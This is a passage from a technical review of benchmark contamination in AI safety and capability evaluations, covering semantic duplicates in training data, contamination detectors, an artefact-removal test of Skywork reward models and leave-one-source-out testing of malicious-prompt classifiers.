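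To check the labeller, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand, including some from every category. The labeller recognised at least 96 per cent of the exact and equivalent pairs. It missed 30.4 per cent of the subset pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 16.5 per cent for MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. It mistook at most 5.5 per cent of the non-duplicates for duplicates.

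Most retrieved pairs are not duplicates, so even that low false-positive rate can produce many wrong flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs are real duplicates. At these rates, the judge would flag about 48 of them, along with up to 52 of the other 950, so about half of its flags could be wrong. For this reason, Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model review every flagged pair.

### What searches of safety data have found

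The Tülu 3 team searched public training sets for items from several safety benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of each benchmark that overlapped with each training set. A dash means the team listed no overlap above 5 per cent.

| Training data | Do-Anything-Now | JailbreakTrigger | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 90.3 | 75.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.2 |
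| WildChat (GPT-4 part) | 54.0 | 9.0 | – | – | – |
| WildGuardMix | 39.7 | 19.0 | – | – | – |
| WildJailbreak | – | – | 6.3 | 8.2 | – |
| ShareGPT | – | – | – | – | 19.1 |

LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and ShareGPT contain real users' conversations with chat models, and some of those users pasted in well-known jailbreaks. Do-Anything-Now prompts combine a long template with a short request, so a match on more than half of a prompt's tokens may involve only the template. Similarly, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* removed about 240 of 6,532 test prompts, and all but 16 of those came from HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, which also combine templates with requests.

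The Tülu 3 team left out LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT and cleaned the other three sets. Cleaning removed only 0.7 per cent of WildJailbreak and 1.1 per cent of WildGuardMix, and the remaining examples came from the same generators and templates as before. Without the safety data, the smaller Tülu 3 model's average safety score after its first stage of alignment training was 74.7 instead of 93.1. An n-gram search can't measure how much of that difference comes from shared origins.

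Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, also checked the safety text they had used late in pretraining for overlap with benchmarks. It overlapped with two of AdvBench's 520 prompts and three of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, but with 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, including 185 exact copies. They excluded the overlapping prompts from their main results.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) searched the training data of their Russian and English guardrail and found overlap with at least 21.3 per cent of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, 10.0 per cent of the attacks in S-Eval and 3.2 per cent of ToxicChat. They also tested the guardrail on 4,417 prompt injections (texts that try to override a model's instructions), in both Russian and English. It caught 99.9 per cent of them in Russian and 88 per cent in English. At least 27.1 per cent of the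 Russian versions overlapped with the training data. The measured overlap for the English versions was low, but the search compared texts only within one language, so it would have missed Russian training items with the same meaning as English test items. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure therefore doesn't show that the English test is independent.

Apart from *StepGuard*'s, these searches mostly compared wording. Nobody seems to have published a search that applies all four steps to refusal or honesty benchmarks. The best evidence on semantic duplicates comes from tests of reasoning and coding.

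### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its training data are public. They embedded a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each problem in MBPP and CodeForces, they took the 0.1 per cent of texts closest to it in each of five training datasets. Their judge then labelled 100 of these texts, either the closest 100 or a random 100.

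Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9 per cent of the CodeForces problems. Checking only the closest match would have found duplicates for just 28.4 per cent of the CodeForces problems. Of the CodeForces duplicates, 63.2 per cent stated a different problem that the same algorithm solves. The researchers call their figures lower bounds, because they did not search most of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms raise the figures. When a judge reads 100 pairs per problem, an error rate of a few per cent is enough to give almost every problem a false duplicate, so the MBPP result depends heavily on the stronger model's review.

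They also found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's final stage of training. The *Olmo 3* report describes an n-gram tool for removing benchmark items, but Olmo 3's developers concentrated on midtraining, an earlier stage, and on long-context data from the same pools. The developers have since corrected the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether published decontamination methods would have removed the semantic duplicates they had confirmed. GPT-4's method, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, did best, removing 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.27 per cent of the MBPP pairs. Olmo 3's own method removed 5.8 and 0.1 per cent, and the method used for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78 and 0.04 per cent. All the methods together, including some standard baselines, removed 10.9 and 0.57 per cent.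 These figures may somewhat understate how well n-gram methods work, because Olmo 3's developers had already used one to clean part of the data, which removed the easiest duplicates. Even so, when a developer runs such a search and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the data contains no semantic duplicates.

### Training on half of a benchmark

A duplicate in the training data does not necessarily raise a score. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves, and on a control benchmark that was supposed to measure a similar ability. They call it "shallow generalisation" when the model improves on the unseen half but not on the control. The unseen half is a same-source test, and the control is an attempt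 at an independent-source test.

The third benchmark, MuSR, consists of murder mysteries that a language model wrote from logic trees. The researchers made semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the same trees or from slightly altered ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The controls were True Detective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
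|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Close non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Close non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
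| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Close non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The effect was clearest on MuSR, where accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves and retold stories helped as much as exact copies. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped but semantic duplicates did not, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half, but they also raised the control score by 11.7 points, so the model apparently learned something about programming that carried over to another test.

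The other two controls are weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective, where guessing gets about 24 per cent, so that score might have stayed flat even if the model's reasoning had improved. ARC-Challenge contains science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The MuSR training items also came with reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning instead, accuracy reached about 82 per cent, so some of the gain depends on which model writes the reasoning.

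### Similar items that were not duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether any training on murder mysteries or coding exercises would raise these scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training texts that were closest to the benchmark items in embedding space but were not duplicates of them. Accuracy hardly changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell by 14 points on ZebraLogic, so a shared topic does not explain the gains. If a safety benchmark and the training data both cover weapons, fraud and self-harm, that alone is not evidence of an inflated score.

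This negative result deserves as much weight as the gains, but it has weaknesses. The closest texts to MuSR had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none was a murder mystery of the same kind. For ZebraLogic, most of the close texts were much easier puzzles, which may be why they did harm. MBPP is the fairest comparison, but its standard errors are about 3.4 points, so the difference between 53.6 per cent with duplicates and 48.8 per cent without could be chance.

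The experiment also did not test whether a shared source matters, because the close texts came from elsewhere in the training data rather than from the people and models that made the benchmarks. The exact-copy runs are more informative, because the seen half of MuSR came from the same generator and templates as the unseen half. Training on the seen half raised accuracy on the unseen half by 21 points, so items from the same source can help a great deal even when items on a similar topic do not. The same kind of training added 6.5 points on the unseen half of ZebraLogic and 2.4 points on the unseen half of MBPP.

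### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Real training data contain a few duplicates among many other examples. For MBPP, about 40 per cent of the closest 0.1 per cent of texts were semantic duplicates, which gives a rate of

*0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004*,

or four duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to MuSR, because they had found no natural duplicates of it in Olmo 3's data. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. They then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 items in the seen half.

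After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates scored higher on the unseen half than those trained without them: 62.4 against 51.0 per cent for Olmo 3 7B, 68.9 against 59.0 for Qwen3 8B, and 74.7 against 63.3 for Qwen3.5 9B. The paper reports these as gains of 10 to 11 points at natural rates. For Olmo 3, there was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse. The rate is also natural only for each item separately. The researchers duplicated all 125 items at once, so duplicates made up 5 per cent of the data.

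None of this work tested refusal or honesty, so applying it to safety benchmarks is an inference. The inference is plausible because safety benchmarks also come from a small number of templates and generators, but a model may learn to refuse from so few examples that duplicates add little. The closest evidence on honesty also weighs against an effect. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on TruthfulQA's own prompts, its TruthfulQA score did not rise. The half-benchmark design would also work for safety. A researcher could train a model on reworded versions of half of HarmBench, then test it on the other half and on harmful requests from another source.

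### Repeated items inside AdvBench and HarmBench

Before splitting a safety benchmark in half, a researcher should check it for near-copies. If there are any, they will end up in both halves, and a model that has seen one half will have seen close versions of items in the other. *Intent Laundering* ran such a check by computing the similarity between all pairs of items within AdvBench and within HarmBench's standard requests. For comparison, it did the same with random samples, matched in size, of GSM8K's maths problems.

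More than 45 per cent of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11 per cent had one at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11 per cent of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94 per cent of the maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16 per cent at 0.85 against 3.5 per cent in its GSM8K sample. For their experiments, the researchers kept one request from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9. This left 207 requests from AdvBench and all 200 from HarmBench.

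These counts are based only on embeddings, so some of the pairs may share an opening and a tone but ask for different things. The comparison with GSM8K makes it unlikely that such pairs account for most of AdvBench's repetition. Much of the repetition comes from the requests' alarming language. Models that refuse these requests comply far more often with versions that leave that language out.

Repetition makes a result look more certain than it is, because a model that refuses one request will usually refuse its near-copies too. A score on AdvBench is therefore closer to evidence from 207 requests than from 520. Repetition can also distort the score. If 40 of a benchmark's 100 requests are versions of a single request, a model that refuses those 40 and half of the other 60 scores 70 per cent, but it has refused only 31 of 61 distinct requests, or 51 per cent. If it had complied with the repeated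 request, its score would have been too low. Benchmarks probably repeat well-known requests most, and safety training probably covers those requests best, so repetition is more likely to raise a score than to lower it.

Evaluators who test on a small sample of AdvBench to save money run a greater risk, since many of the sampled items may come from the same group. Adding a second benchmark doesn't necessarily help, because benchmarks can share items. For example, 25 of the 313 items in StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, come directly from AdvBench.

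## Testing a model whose training data are closed

When a developer publishes neither its alignment data nor a full list of the sources, outsiders can test only the model itself. Some developers provide only the model's responses, while others also reveal the probability it gives each token, or release the weights. Most tests that use this access look for memorised test items, and few can detect training data that merely share an origin with the benchmark.

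### How predictable the test items are

Training makes a model assign higher probability to the text it trains on, so a text that a model finds unusually predictable may have been in its training data. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, built a test called Min-K% Prob on this idea. It takes the *k* per cent of tokens in a text *x* that the model found least likely and averages their log-probabilities:

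*Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)*,

where the sum covers only those tokens and *E* is their number. Unseen text usually contains a few surprising words, which pull the average down. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the text counts as seen. Min-K%++, a later version that *Gap-K%* (2026) describes, normalises the log-probabilities first but otherwise works the same way.

Shi and colleagues tried the test on 394 old Wikipedia pages about events, which the models had probably seen, and 394 pages about events from 2023 onwards, which they could not have seen. They measured AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. With *k* set to 20, the average AUC was 0.72, against 0.67 for a simple average over all tokens. Paraphrasing the pages with ChatGPT barely changed the results.

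In the detector's own benchmark, every seen page described an old event and every unseen page a new one, so the date is a source cue. A model could find the old events more predictable because it had read about them elsewhere, even if it had never seen those pages. This weakens the evidence that the detector would be useful for finding semantic duplicates.

A high score is also ambiguous as evidence of shared provenance, because the model may have trained on the item itself, on other items from the same template, or on a lot of ordinary text that resembles it. The test also works less well on short texts, such as safety prompts. For a HarmBench request of average length, the score would be based on about four tokens.

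### Whether the model knows the order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test with a known false-positive rate. If a benchmark's items are in random order, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to the published order than to any other, but a model that memorised the file may assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled versions.

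The evaluator joins the items into one long text, computes its log-probability, and repeats this for *m* random shufflings. The p-value is

*p = (number of shufflings more likely than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)*.

This test needs many shufflings to produce a very small p-value, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into consecutive blocks. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

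They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, each inserted between one and 100 times. The block version detected every test set that appeared ten times or more, including 1,000 TruthfulQA items (p = 3 × 10⁻¹³), but none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. They then ran the test on public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, was borderline after they adjusted for the number of tests.

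The test can't detect shared provenance, because learning a benchmark's template makes all its items more predictable to a model, whatever their order. Oren and colleagues say the test covers only verbatim copies of a test set, not training on the sources used to build it. It would probably also miss test prompts that entered alignment data as separate, shuffled examples, as TruthfulQA's prompts did in UltraFeedback. And it can raise false alarms if a benchmark lists its items by category, because a model may assign a higher probability to an order that groups similar items.

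### Comparing the score with other models' scores

A third approach ignores how a model came by its score and asks whether the score holds up elsewhere. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, call a model contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its result on a similar reference benchmark would predict. Because one benchmark may simply be harder, they make the prediction from a set of other models:

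1. Run about 20 reference models on both benchmarks.
2. Find where the suspect model ranks among them on the reference benchmark.
3. Read off the score that a model of the same rank gets on the original benchmark.
4. Subtract this expected score from the suspect model's actual score.

In symbols, the estimated inflation is

*δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M))*,

where *S* and *S_ref* are the model's scores on the original and reference benchmarks, and *H* is a smooth curve through the reference models' pairs of scores. In their illustration, a model scores 60 per cent on the reference benchmark, which predicts 37 per cent on the original. It actually scores 72, so *δ* is 35 points. Repeated resampling of the models and items gives a confidence bound.

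The reference benchmark determines what the method can detect. Rewordings of the original items reveal a model that memorised their wording, and newly generated items of the same kind reveal a model that learned particular items. Neither helps much in detecting shared provenance. That requires a separate benchmark that tests the same ability but is built from other sources.

That is also the least tested use of the method. In controlled experiments, Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on half of a benchmark. ConStat detected 89 per cent of the cases with reworded items as the reference and 98 per cent with new items, and its estimates closely tracked the true inflation. They ran no such experiment with a separate benchmark as the reference, where a difference between the two benchmarks may look like inflation. Microsoft's small model Phi-2, for example, scored 39 points higher on the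 maths benchmark GSM8K than its MathQA score predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format caused the gap, since GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning but MathQA requires it to choose a letter immediately.

Applying ConStat to safety raises two more problems. If most of the reference models trained on the same public safety datasets, they share the tested model's advantage, and the comparison won't reveal it. The curve *H* also assumes that models good at one test are usually good at the other. This is reasonable for school maths but less so for safety, because developers may disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat only on maths, science, general knowledge and common sense.

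### How further training hides the signal

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, are harder to test. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two ordinary chat models on clean data plus half the questions from six maths and science benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model tries each question several times and learns from the attempts that earn the most reward. Before and after this stage, they measured how well each of ten detectors separated the seen half of the questions from the unseen half.

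The table gives AUC in per cent for the five detectors that worked at all on the model built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Detector | Signal | Before GRPO | After GRPO on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Probability compared with a model trained on similar data | 89.1 | 80.1 |
| Loss | Average probability of all tokens | 75.5 | 61.3 |
| Min-K% | Probability of the least likely tokens | 75.0 | 61.3 |
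| Max-K% | Probability of the most likely tokens | 69.8 | 52.4 |
| Ref | Probability compared with another model | 65.5 | 58.1 |

The other five, including Min-K%++, scored between 50 and 56 even before GRPO. LiRA did best but needs data similar to the developer's, which an outsider rarely has. After a longer run of 156 training steps, Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% performed about as well as guessing.

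Wang and colleagues report that the model's scores were still inflated by 7.1 points on average, but they compare it with a clean model that had no GRPO. Compared with a clean model that had the same GRPO stage, the difference is 5.0 points. They trace the loss of detection signal to clipping, a standard technique that limits how much one update can change the model. When they removed clipping from GRPO, the Loss detector's AUC fell by only 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

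In a second experiment, finished reasoning models were fine-tuned on half of each benchmark as the last step of training. One model's average score rose from 48.4 to 60.1 per cent, yet almost every detector performed close to chance. The models' confidence had risen about as much on the unseen half as on the seen half. These detectors look for a gap between seen and unseen items, so they fail when training raises confidence about equally on both. Training data that share a benchmark's origin but not its items could raise confidence on every item in the same way.

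Detectors designed for reinforcement learning do somewhat better. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, ask a model to solve a problem, then show it the solution and ask for a different one. At each token, they measure the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its predictions,

*H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)*,

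where the sum covers every possible next token *v*. If uncertainty rises and falls in nearly the same pattern in both solutions, the model is probably stuck on a path that training rewarded. The average AUC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for another, while Min-K% managed 0.49 and 0.42. This is too weak to settle whether a model trained on a particular item. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, report better detection than methods based on outputs by measuring changes across a model's internal layers, which requires access to the weights.

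Neither method addresses shared origins. Two of Tao and colleagues' four datasets were computer-generated logic puzzles, and the "clean" puzzles came from the same kind of generator as the training puzzles. If a detector had flagged the clean puzzles because of this common origin, the evaluation would have counted those flags as errors.

### Removing an artefact from JudgeBench

An outsider can also edit the benchmark to remove a quirk of its items. If a model has learned the quirk instead of the ability the items measure, its score should fall. This test can detect shared origins because a model can learn the quirk from other items with the same template.

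Skywork AI, whose earlier training data overlapped with RewardBench, released a second series of reward models in July 2025. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the flagship model beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) found this suspicious, partly because the team had not released the training data. The result stood out on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses to a hard question is correct. There, a model with eight billion parameters that produces a score without reasoning rivalled much larger reasoning models.

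JudgeBench's 154 knowledge items come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. JudgeBench adds an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Zhilin Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. The responses still stated the answer once, so a model that judges correctness should have done as well as before.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for five Skywork models. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives each model's drop as a share of its lead over guessing, which scores 50 per cent.

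| Model | Original | Edited | Drop in points | Items lost | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 flagship (Llama 3.1 8B, extra data) | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 21 | 45% |
| V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 7 | 19% |
| V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 9 | 30% |
| v0.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 8–9 | 65% |
| v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 9 | 60% |

Zhilin Wang concluded that the flagship was substantially more overfitted to these items than its siblings and was possibly, but not definitely, trained on benchmark data. The closest comparison is with the second model, which shares the flagship's base and 26 million of its training pairs. The flagship also trained on pairs from a discarded pool of 14 million, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped.

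The flagship lost 14 more items than this sibling, or 9.1 points. Zhilin Wang published only totals, so the uncertainty depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction. Suppose the edit turned *c* wrong verdicts into right ones for each model, and that the two models' changes were independent. The variance of the difference, in items, is then

*(21 + 2c − 21²/154) + (7 + 2c − 7²/154) ≈ 24.8 + 4c*.

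The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.4 points with *c* = 0 and includes zero with *c* = 7 or more. It would be narrower if the two models tended to change their verdicts on the same items. The evidence for the flagship's own drop is stronger, because its interval stays above zero even if all 30 of its original errors became correct.

The scores also vary between evaluators. Liu and colleagues' figure for the sibling on the original items is 76.6 per cent, three items higher than Zhilin Wang's. With the higher figure, the flagship would have lost only 11 more items than the sibling, and the interval would barely exclude zero even with *c* = 0.

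The drops could also have innocent explanations. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that leading reward models lose a lot of accuracy after minor edits that preserve meaning. These Skywork models compute their score at the last token of the response, so deleting letters near the end changes the text just before that point. The v0.1 model lost 5.5 points even though its training data date from September 2024, a month before JudgeBench appeared, so a drop of about five points doesn't require training on JudgeBench. The flagship also started with a higher score, and the two oldest models lost a larger share of their lead over guessing than it did.

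The repeated letters may also carry real information about which response is better. *JudgeBench* (2024) used string matching and GPT-4o-mini to check which responses were correct. If responses that ignored the instruction were more likely to fail this check, a model that rewarded the repeated letters would do better on the original items. A user might also reasonably prefer a response that follows the instruction.

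Zhilin Wang also argues that the Llama base may have contributed, because the Llama model beat the Qwen model after training on the same data. The gaps were 10.2 points on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, and 6.6 on JudgeBench. Wang's post reports them as 13.4 and 10, but those figures match the flagship's scores in Liu and colleagues' table, and the flagship had extra training data.

### Skywork's own account

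Liu and colleagues collected their 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99 per cent of the pairs contain text written by language models. They removed any example that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark's first prompt. They then searched prompts and responses for shared runs of five to 13 words, used a language model to discard coincidental matches, and found no further contamination. The language model's name includes the date July 2025, so they probably added this second check after the first version of the report.

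In the JudgeBench test, the sentence asking for the repeated letter is 15 words long, so the first filter, if it worked as described, should have caught any training example containing it word for word. This counts against the idea that the flagship learned the exact template, though a reworded version could have passed the filter. Someone could also have dismissed a match as a stock phrase. Liu and colleagues say that about 23 per cent of the examples flagged in the first round were false positives, which they identified by hand. A shared template with a different question inside it might well look like a false positive.

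Skywork does not appear to have replied publicly to Zhilin Wang. Wang also complained in the post that the report never tested whether the reward models help train a better chat model. The report's current version includes such a test in an appendix.

The evidence suggests that the flagship depends on the format of these items, probably more than its closest sibling does. It is still unclear whether the flagship learned this from JudgeBench, from similar data or from neither. An inexpensive next step would be to repeat the test on more items. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) notes that JudgeBench has a second set of responses, written by Claude models, which also includes 154 MMLU-Pro items.

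### Choosing an artefact to remove

The weaknesses of the JudgeBench test suggest a procedure for the next one:

1. **List the candidates.** Look for wording or formatting that appears in most of the benchmark's items but rarely elsewhere. Comparing the items with their original source helps, as it did with MMLU-Pro, and so does a classifier trained to recognise which dataset an item came from.
2. **Check that the task survives.** Ask people who don't know the purpose of the edit to answer both versions of a sample. Drop any artefact whose removal changes the correct answer. For harmful requests, the edited version must ask for the same thing and be just as dangerous. A stock opening is therefore a safer choice than alarming vocabulary, which may be part of what makes the intent clear.
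3. **Check the labels.** Count how often the artefact appears in the better and worse responses. If the counts differ, its removal takes away a clue to the answer, and a drop no longer points to the template alone.
4. **Prepare control edits.** Delete a similar amount of unimportant text from the same place, and separately replace the artefact with an equivalent, such as an instruction to put the answer letter in brackets. A model that is merely brittle should lose about as much from these edits.
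5. **Add the artefact to other items.** Put the five-letter instruction and matching strings into MMLU-Pro questions that JudgeBench doesn't use. If the suspect model improves on these and other models don't, it has probably learned the template.
6. **Choose comparison models.** Include at least one that predates the benchmark and several with similar starting scores, so that they have as much to lose.
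7. **Fix the plan, then publish every verdict.** Choose the edit and the comparison before scoring any model. Afterwards, report how many verdicts changed in each direction for each model, so that readers can calculate the interval themselves.

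## Holding out whole sources

Evaluators who can retrain a model can test it more directly than by editing the benchmark. They can leave one source out of the training data entirely and measure how well the model does on that source. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation repeats this for every source. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that detect harmful prompts, because it is practical to retrain them many times.

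Let *𝒟 = {D₁, …, D_K}* be the available datasets, and let *f* with a subscript be the classifier trained on the datasets in the subscript. The score for dataset *i* is

*LODOᵢ = Metric(f_{𝒟∖Dᵢ}, Dᵢ)*,

where *𝒟∖Dᵢ* means every dataset except *Dᵢ*, and the metric can be accuracy or any other measure. Random cross-validation instead shuffles all the data together and splits them into parts, usually five. It trains on four parts, tests on the fifth and repeats until each part has served as the test. Every source then appears in both training and test.

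Suppose a benchmark combines 100 prompts from each of four sources. The short instructions and role-play stories are all harmful, while the trivia questions and office emails are all harmless. In format, the instructions and trivia questions most resemble each other, as do the stories and emails. A classifier that has learned only format gives each new prompt the label of the training source it most resembles. Under five-fold cross-validation, the training data include about 80 prompts from each source, so the classifier labels every test prompt correctly. When the instructions are held out, the closest remaining source is the trivia questions, so it labels all 100 instructions harmless. The same error occurs when each of the other sources is held out. The classifier therefore scores 100 per cent under cross-validation and 0 per cent with whole sources held out, whereas one that had learned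 to detect harm would do well on both tests.

### Eighteen datasets and four models

Fomin (2026) made this comparison in *When Benchmarks Lie* for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47 per cent of them malicious. The datasets included AdvBench, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, as well as harmless material such as emails from Enron. Each classifier was a linear probe, a simple statistical model that classifies prompts using a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Fomin merged two of the datasets, which left 17 to hold out.

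The table gives each probe's AUC for ranking malicious prompts above harmless ones.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Source held out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points, a discrepancy too small to matter. The Llama probe misranked about one pair in 250 under cross-validation and about one in 11 when the source was new.

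This did not show up on the official test sets. Six of the datasets include one, and the Llama probe's AUC on those test sets was 0.997. The next table compares the probe's accuracy on each official test set with its accuracy when the whole dataset was held out.

| Dataset | Malicious | Official test set | Source held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
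| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so the small gaps are imprecise. The large gaps are much bigger than sampling noise would produce.

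It is also hard to predict which held-out sources a probe will do badly on. The Llama probe caught 90.8 per cent of AdvBench requests when AdvBench was held out, but 42.8 per cent of HarmBench requests when HarmBench was held out, although both datasets contain direct requests for harmful help. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, the probe caught 98.9 per cent using Llama's activations and none using those of the smallest Qwen model.

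Some of the drop in AUC may come from how Fomin pooled the results. The held-out scores come from 17 separately trained probes, and the best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A probe could separate malicious from harmless prompts within a new dataset and still score all of them too low, which would lower the pooled AUC. That error would also affect anyone who runs a detector at one fixed threshold, but it is easier to fix than an inability to tell the prompts apart.

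### When the source gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. In those eleven, anything that reveals the source also reveals the label, as in the example of the stories and emails. To measure how recognisable the sources were, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify each prompt's dataset. It was right 96.6 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 5.6 per cent for 18 datasets.

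That classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one concept that a person can interpret. A classifier that used the raw activations identified the dataset correctly 89.1 per cent of the time.

Alignment data also carry source cues. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) took seven collections of conversations with chat models and removed telltale markers such as privacy placeholders. A classifier given only the users' messages identified the right collection 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing. It did best on HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic whose prompts came from paid crowdworkers, identifying 86 per cent of its conversations. Differences in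 subject matter explained little of the classifier's accuracy. When Suh and Chang matched pairs of collections on topic, type of request, pattern of follow-up and length, accuracy at telling them apart fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 74.9 and 83.2 per cent.

A recognisable source does not prove that a safety classifier relies on it. To look for reliance, Fomin measured how much the weight on each feature depends on any single dataset. Let *wⱼ* be the weight of feature *j* in the classifier trained on all the data, and *wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾* its weight after retraining without dataset *i*. The feature's retention is

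*rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)*.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which falls to 0.3 when Mosscap is left out but stays above 1.8 when any other source is left out. Its retention is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, so most of its weight depends on Mosscap. Fomin counted a feature as a source cue if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28 per cent were source cues for Llama and 44 per cent for Gemma. These figures depend heavily on the cut-off. Llama's falls to 14 per cent at a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56 per cent at 0.7.

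Six of Llama's 14 source cues were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. Someone who checked only that ratio would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack. One of the six kept 3 per cent of its weight when the Jayavibhav source was left out.

A feature will also have low retention if it detects a genuine kind of attack that only one dataset contains. Mosscap supplied nearly all the attempts to extract a password from a model, and it accounted for six of the flagged features. Some of those six may be good detectors of password extraction. An evaluator can use retention to choose which features to inspect, but someone still has to look at what activates them.

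### Corrections that did not close the gap

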